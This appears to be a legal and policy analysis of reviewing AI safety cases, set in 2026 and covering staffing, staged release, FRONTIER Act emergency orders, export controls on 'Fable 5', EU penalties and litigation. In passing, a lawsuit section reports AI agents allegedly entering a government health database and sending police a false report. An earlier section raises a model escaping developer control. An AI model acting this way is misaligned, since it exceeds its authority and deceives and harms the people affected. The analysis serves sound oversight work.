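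Cutting the window to 45 days would reduce the average number of open reviews to about 3.7, but the authority would still need ten reviewers because the amount of work would be the same. It would also have to assign more of them to each model. Four person-months of work takes about three people to finish in 45 days, and about six to finish in 21. Six people can't always divide a safety case neatly, since somebody has to understand how the whole argument fits together.

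Ten reviewers would be enough only if the models arrived at an even pace, but developers often release models close together to avoid falling behind one another. If all five developers submitted a model in the same month, the reviews would take 20 person-months. Ten reviewers would need two months to finish them, and anything submitted in the meantime would have to wait.

Suppose the number of releases doubles to 60 a year. To keep up, the authority would need 20 reviewers, with 15 reviews open on average. If it still had ten, it could finish only 30 reviews a year. After a year, 30 models would be waiting, and a new one would have to wait about a year. If a review that ran out of time counted as approval, about half the models would go on sale without a finished review. If it counted as rejection, developers would soon demand that Congress abolish the authority.

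The reviewers could also spend half as long on each model. This is probably the most likely outcome, and it would be the hardest to notice because every review would still finish on time. The authority should therefore report how many hours it spent on each safety case as well as the date of its decision.

An authority needs to hire enough people to review the releases it expects next year, with some slack for busy months, because finding ten more qualified people at short notice would be harder than paying them.

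### Staged release, extensions and provisional approval

When a review is not finished on time, there are several options between automatic approval and an indefinite block. One is a staged release, in which the developer gives the model to a small group while the review continues. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.6, whose limited stage lasted twelve days.

Releasing the model first to a small group of vetted customers can reveal faults that testers missed, and the developer can cut off their access if something goes wrong. But these customers' good behaviour is weak evidence of how hard it would be for a criminal to misuse the model. A staged release offers even less protection against a model that might escape its developer's control, since that may be possible with only fifty customers. Early access also gives the chosen customers an advantage over their competitors, so whoever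 picks them has some commercial power. The first stage should have a published end date and published criteria for moving on.

An AI law could handle extensions as American merger law does. Companies planning a large merger must normally wait 30 days, and the government can extend the wait by asking for more information. The extra period, usually another 30 days, begins only when the companies have supplied that information, so they gain nothing by answering slowly. The AI law could also allow only one extension and require written reasons for it, so that an official couldn't delay a model by asking one question after another.

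A rough calculation shows when an extension is worth having. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, and a finished review would catch nine dangerous models out of ten. Releasing a model without finishing its review then carries an expected harm of $1 billion, and finishing the review would avoid $900 million of that. A month's extension is worthwhile if the delay costs society less than $900 million. If a dangerous model has only a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the extension avoids $90 million, and a month's delay to a very useful model could easily cost more. (This ignores harmless models that the review would reject by mistake. It also assumes that unfinished cases are no worse than average, which is probably too optimistic.)

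Provisional approval lets the model go on sale before all the evidence is in, on condition that the developer supplies the rest later. The FDA does this often. More than one in ten new drug approvals since 1992 relied on a substitute measure, such as a laboratory result expected to predict a real benefit, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. But *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* notes that the later studies have not consistently arrived in time to guide doctors, and that it is unclear how far the agency can make companies finish them on time.

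A developer whose model is already on sale under provisional approval has little reason to hurry with the missing tests. An AI authority could deal with this by making the approval expire after, say, 90 days unless the developer had delivered the tests and the authority had accepted them. But the authority would be under pressure to renew approval for a model that millions of people had built into their work. Provisional approval would also be meaningless for a model whose weights the developer had published.

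### Starting before launch day

Much of the time pressure comes from making the decision just before launch. By then the developer has paid for the training, promised the model to customers and perhaps heard that a rival is about to release its own, so each day of review clearly hurts its business. Starting the review before training would ease this pressure, because a delay would hold up a plan rather than a finished product.

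In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol, and the ability to shut the model down fully, before starting to train it. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would not have required the state to approve the protocol. But a licensing body could also act before training starts, examining the developer's security and its plans for stopping if a test went badly.

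A review before training can't replace a later one, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can get some of the work done early. If reviewers spent two of their four person-months on the developer's security, monitoring and plans while the model was training, three people instead of six could finish the review in 21 days. However, reviewers might grow attached to a plan they had already approved and judge the finished model more leniently as a result.

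A further check before internal use would cover hazards that arise long before launch, like those behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. The default rule is awkward here because employees have to use a model to test it. A sensible rule might let a small team test the model in a sealed environment without waiting for a decision, but require one before the model gets internet access or goes to the rest of the staff.

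Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest periodic assessments that don't depend on a launch. Anthropic's framework would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any model used internally that is substantially riskier than those on sale. OpenAI wants certified assessors to examine "highly capable internal deployments" periodically. Regular assessments would let reviewers learn a developer's systems before the next deadline, which should shorten the review at launch. But six months is longer than the gap between recent models, so a developer could start using a new model internally and release it between two reports.

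### When an accepted model changes

Developers keep changing models after release, so any timetable could become unworkable if too many updates count as new releases. If five developers each updated a model weekly and every update needed a full review, it would take about 87 reviewers to complete the 260 reviews a year. OpenAI proposes clear thresholds for which later versions need another evaluation, but leaves others to write them.

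Anthropic's framework has a more specific rule, but it governs when a developer must publish a new system card (a document describing a model's abilities and tests), not when it needs permission. A new card is due if the model is materially more capable, in one of the listed areas of risk, than any covered model the developer has deployed before. It is also due if the safeguards are materially weaker than those on an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The second condition is valuable because it would apply to a developer that quietly loosened the filters around a model without changing the model itself.

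A series of small updates could avoid triggering the first condition if a reviewer used it unchanged. Suppose each update makes a model 3% better at hacking exercises than the one before, and nobody considers 3% material. After ten updates the model is about 34% better, and no update has triggered a review. Comparing each update with the last version a reviewer accepted, rather than the last one deployed, would solve this.

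Developers should be able to make a model safer without waiting for a review. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had found, a 45-day review would have left the weakness in place for that long. The developer could install such a fix at once and notify the reviewer, who could check afterwards that it worked and hadn't created another weakness.

For larger changes, the reviewer could examine only the parts of the safety case that the change affects. If 10 of the 30 yearly releases were new models needing four person-months each, and the other 20 were updates needing one each, the total would fall from 120 person-months to 60, and five reviewers could do the work. The saving depends on the developer identifying the affected parts honestly, and on the reviewer checking a few of the parts listed as unaffected. For example, a new tool that lets a model run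 programs could undermine a claim about hacking that the developer had listed as unchanged.

New evidence can also undermine a safety case when the model hasn't changed, as happened when Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards. Serious new evidence should therefore start a review even if the developer has changed nothing. That review should have its own deadline and its own rule on whether the model stays available in the meantime.

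## What follows in law when a safety case is refused?

A refusal stops a model only if a law requires the developer to comply. When METR called Anthropic's August risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, Anthropic could lawfully continue as before. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have private verifiers report on the largest developers and would also let the commerce secretary stop a model with an emergency order. The bill has stalled, but it shows in some detail what a binding refusal would involve.

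### How an emergency order would work

Under the U.S. House bill, the secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, the definition requires only the risk to be present, so the disaster itself could be years away. A judge might still interpret "imminent" to mean that the disaster must be near.

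The secretary would need some positive reason to think the model could help cause a disaster. As under Anthropic's October draft, a gap in the safety case would not be enough by itself.

The secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger were too urgent for that, the secretary could act at once, but would have to explain the urgency in writing and then promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

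The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate", and the secretary may choose the hearing officer, so this burden of proof may be easier to meet than it sounds.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day would have a decision by day 31, so the order would end by day 38 unless a final order had replaced it. If the provisional order lapsed before the secretary issued a final one, the developer could put the model back on sale, and the secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

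A final order requires a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. One provisional order and one final order could keep a model off the market for 135 days, nearly twice the ten weeks that separated GPT-5.6 from GPT-6 Astra.

If the secretary has published methods for assessing these risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that uses them. But publication is optional, so the secretary could avoid this requirement by publishing no methods. The secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but may ignore the advice.

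Every order must state what would end it and, if the developer could remove the danger, explain how. The developer may apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days, but any later application must be based on new facts.

### What has to stop, and for whom

An order could halt all work on a model, or it could bar only its sale to certain customers or its use without a particular safeguard. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. An order would do little about published weights, because a stranger running a downloaded copy is not acting in concert with the developer.

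Customers would also have to stop using the model, although only the developer could ask for a hearing. After Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools that called the model automatically, and to check their contracts and data rules before moving the work to another model.

A developer that disobeyed an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, which is only about 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its October 2026 rate. But the attorney general could also get a court order requiring compliance, and anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, including an executive, could go to prison for up to ten years.

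To argue that a final order was unlawful, the developer would also have to challenge it in a separate case, and obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. It couldn't ignore the order, wait for the government to sue, and make the argument then.

### When a judge could step in

Only the federal district court in Washington, DC, could review an emergency order, and its decision could be appealed to the DC Circuit. The district court could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or broke the law. It would have to schedule the case within ten days of filing, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

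The court could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. If Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had imposed the eighteen days of controls on Fable 5 through a provisional order, Anthropic could have had a hearing within his department but probably no ruling from a judge.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency powers themselves violate the Constitution. The exception might not help a developer that accused the secretary of using a valid power to punish a critic, because the developer would be challenging the order rather than the power. A court might hear the claim anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

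The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued on that ground. This looks like a response to the Fable episode, but it would not necessarily prevent another one. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might use the models. A future secretary could send the same letter, insist that the concern was espionage rather than catastrophe, and leave a court to decide whether that was the real reason.

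### The export law behind the Fable directive

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern specific customers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

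Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That rule is an odd basis for shutting out a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Inside the United States, giving a foreigner controlled technology counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

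Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply would probably fail. Engineers can similarly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

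Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority more plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. But that would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers, which the two sides disputed. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

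It is hard to get a court to settle these questions. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export controls from that act's rules on public consultation and court review. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or had no power to act at all, though the second argument seldom succeeds.

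The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the directive. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for the court to vacate.

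### Fines and appeals in the European Union

Before the European Commission requests that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make those promises binding.

A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum would be $1.95 billion, or about eleven days' turnover. A company would have to defy a FRONTIER Act order for 195 days to owe as much, although the European penalty does not include prison.

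The developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, usually within two months, and can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They are more cautious about complex technical judgements, where they mainly check for clear errors, faulty reasoning and unfair procedure. Because the AI Act calls a withdrawal measure a "request", the developer might have to show that the measure is a binding decision and can therefore be challenged.

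A General Court case typically takes more than a year, and the challenged decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. A developer could therefore win long after it had replaced the model, so the early ruling on suspension may matter more than the final judgment.

| Route | Warning before it takes effect | Largest penalties | Ordinary court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Yes, unless too urgent | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | Only once there is a final order |
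| US export control letter | None required | Twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if higher; 20 years in prison | Excluded |
| EU measure | Yes, unless too urgent | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Yes, but slow |

### How closely do courts check an expert's refusal?

American judges rarely redo an agency's scientific work. The best recent guide to how they might treat a rejected safety case is a dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes. The law bars a new tobacco product from sale unless its maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In 2021 the FDA rejected more than a million applications for flavoured e-cigarette products, and two of the applicants argued that the agency had misled them about what evidence it wanted.

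The companies won in a federal appeals court, but the US Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The FDA had not promised to accept any particular kind of study. It had said that companies without well-controlled trials would need other rigorous evidence, and it found that these companies had none. An internal memo had called the lack of such studies a "fatal flaw". The agency had replaced that memo and said it had not relied on it, and the Court accepted this.

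Safety cases are similar in that the developer carries the burden of proof, the legal standard is broad, and the reviewer may refuse because the evidence is too weak without showing that the product is harmful. If Congress created an AI authority with the power of prior approval, a developer probably could not overturn a refusal just by finding experts who disagreed. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* describes the decision as a reminder that agencies still receive deference after *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Judges would therefore decide what "catastrophic risk" means in law but mostly let the authority judge whether the hacking tests were good enough.

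Courts' deference to the government has limits even in national security. On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims against the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, which it wrote after taking two of the three actions the memo was meant to justify. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable its software during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that the company had no access to its models once the Pentagon had installed them.

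The Pentagon then switched to a different concern, that a future version might contain hidden flaws. The judge found that its reasons appeared to be a pretext, partly because it had kept negotiating a contract with the company it portrayed as a saboteur. A higher court could disagree. But the ruling shows that a reviewer can lose in court, even when judges defer to it, if it decides first and finds the evidence afterwards.

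### Refusals under unwritten or changing standards

An agency may change its standards if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers those who relied on the old ones. Suppose an AI authority publishes guidance that ten attempts at each hacking exercise are enough, then rejects a safety case for using fewer than a hundred. The developer would have a strong appeal. If the authority had asked only for "enough attempts to show the model's best performance", it would probably win, because it had never promised to accept ten.

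This gives officials a reason to keep their guidance vague. An agency can't contradict a standard it never published, so the rule about changing standards would have been of little use to Anthropic over Fable 5. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned afterward that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to recalls.

The Supreme Court declined to decide whether the FDA should have set its standards through a formal rule, with public comment, instead of developing them case by case. An AI authority will face the same uncertainty, since it will have to judge some models before it knows enough to write good rules. Congress could settle the question by letting the authority set standards case by case for a few years, provided it publishes its reasons each time.

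Courts can also overlook an agency's mistake if it made no difference. The FDA had said marketing plans were critical, but didn't read the ones these two companies submitted. It argued that reading them would have changed nothing, because it had refused other companies with very similar plans. The Supreme Court sent that question back to the appeals court. A reviewer who skipped part of an AI safety case might make the same argument, but would have few comparable refusals to point to.

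### Constitutional objections

A developer might argue that a model is speech, and that banning its release is a "prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. This argument has some precedent. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein could publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

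The usual reply is that the government may regulate what software does even if people use it to express ideas. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the unlocking. A refusal based on a model's ability to hack power companies is easier to defend on this ground than one based on the opinions in its output. Courts would almost certainly strike down an American version of China's tests for criticism of the state. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would have a better free speech claim than one selling an agent that acts on its own.

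If courts did treat a model as protected speech, the procedure would have to change. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unprotected. Anthropic's October draft bill would come closer to meeting that test than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft bill, the government must persuade a judge before suspending a model, while the FRONTIER Act would allow up to 45 days of suspension without ordinary court review.

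Retaliation is a separate objection, and Anthropic has already won on it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the government, which would be unlawful whether or not a model is speech. The court also held that the government, having shown no urgency, should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models. Officials would have a better claim to urgency over a public model with a working jailbreak, because anyone might use the jailbreak that day.

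Congress can choose how much notice to require. Lawfare compares two laws on supply chain risks. One gives a company 30 days' notice, a chance to respond, and review in the DC Circuit. The other, which the Pentagon used, provides no notice and can bar court review. Even so, the judge held that officials who follow a statute must still meet the Constitution's requirement of fair procedure.

Another objection is that Congress did not clearly grant the power. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political importance. An article in War on the Rocks argues that, if courts apply this doctrine to AI, only a clear statute will support a lasting federal system for restricting models. The article proposes a review agency that would bear the burden of proof and whose orders would lapse if it missed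 its deadlines. The doctrine threatens improvised uses of export law far more than the FRONTIER Act, which explicitly grants its emergency power.

Letting private verifiers veto a safety case would raise a further problem, because the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helps to run, partly because a public agency keeps control. A private verifier's refusal would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if a public official could overrule it.

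### Does a yes or a no count in later lawsuits?

Suppose a reviewer finds a serious weakness but has no veto, the developer releases the model anyway, and someone uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital could cite the reviewer's report to show that the developer was warned. The report would be most damaging to the developer if the attack exploited the same weakness. If the reviewer had only found that the developer's tests were poor, the hospital would still have to prove that the model was dangerous and that it contributed to the attack.

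The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from public records requests but would not bar plaintiffs from using them in court. The possibility of their use in court would give developers a reason to act on criticism, but also a reason to dispute a report's wording before the verifier signs it. By contrast, Congress has barred plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air accidents in lawsuits for damages. That makes it easier for people to be candid with investigators, but victims have to establish the cause themselves.

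A new EU directive on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or other safety intervention by an authority. A Commission measure against a model could therefore help people who later sue over injuries or damaged property.

Whether approval protects a company from lawsuits depends on the statute and on how thorough the review was. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose balloon catheter burst in his artery during heart treatment could not sue under state law over the safety of its design or labelling, because the FDA had approved the device and a federal statute barred states from adding different requirements. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such approval. In 1996, the Court had refused the same protection to the maker of a device that went through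 a quicker type of review, which took about 20 hours on average. In 2009, it held that FDA approval of a drug did not block a patient's claim about inadequate warnings, because the drug law had no similar bar on state requirements.

The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months (roughly 640 hours) on it. That is closer to a thorough device review than a quick one, but the reviewers had no established tests, so a full liability shield would be premature. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't give developers one, although a developer could show a jury a favourable report as evidence that it had been careful. Several state bills would go further and make certification a defence.

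### Can anyone sue the reviewer?

Americans generally can't sue the federal government over an official's poor judgement, but they may be able to sue if an official skipped a required step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine claimed that the government had licensed it without receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because officials had no discretion to ignore that requirement. So if a law required an AI authority to rerun certain tests before accepting a safety case, and the authority didn't, victims might have a claim.

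A developer whose safety case was wrongly refused could usually get the decision reversed but not recover its lost sales. European courts are reluctant to award damages. In 2001 the European Commission wrongly blocked a merger between Schneider Electric and Legrand, and Schneider later claimed €1.66 billion. In 2009 the Court of Justice limited its compensation to the cost of taking part in the reopened merger review.

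Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would have more to fear in court from wrongly reporting that a model is dangerous than from wrongly reporting that it is safe. A safety law should create the opposite incentive. The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, but this immunity covers only losses that result "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If a verifier wrongly reported that a safe model was dangerous, the immunity would not apply because no catastrophe would have occurred, and the developer could try to sue for its lost business. The verifier and developer could limit this liability in their contract, but the developer would have little reason to agree. Congress could fix the problem by extending the immunity to critical reports made in good faith.

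### A court as the first to decide

In November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, went to court without waiting for a regulator. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs want a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

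The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's share offering documents, which warn that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Besides OpenAI's July break-in, it lists later incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

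California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits' complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. It also reports that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

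The plaintiffs face several obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which is hard for groups worried mainly about a future disaster. The companies can argue that California already chose, in SB 53, to regulate frontier AI through disclosure. California judges may also decline to issue an order that would draw them into complex economic policy, as an order halting an industry's main activity surely would. The companies' warnings are evidence that they take the risk seriously, but not that any particular model is unsafe.

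If a lawsuit survives the early motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Their experts might then be able to test the companies' safety claims against the evidence. Most outside reviewers lack these powers. METR, for example, could not compel Anthropic to hand over documents or its executives to testify.

The judge would still be badly placed to act as a regulator, because the court has no technical staff and the case could take years. An order would bind only these defendants, so other developers could continue. The plaintiffs have asked for a general freeze, which doesn't require the judge to examine any model's safety case. A narrower order might suit a court better. If the judge found a company's practices unlawful, the court could require an independent expert to review each new model before release, much as judges appoint monitors for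 companies that have broken the law. The judge would then have to choose the expert, set a deadline and decide how much risk was acceptable, without any guidance from the legislature.
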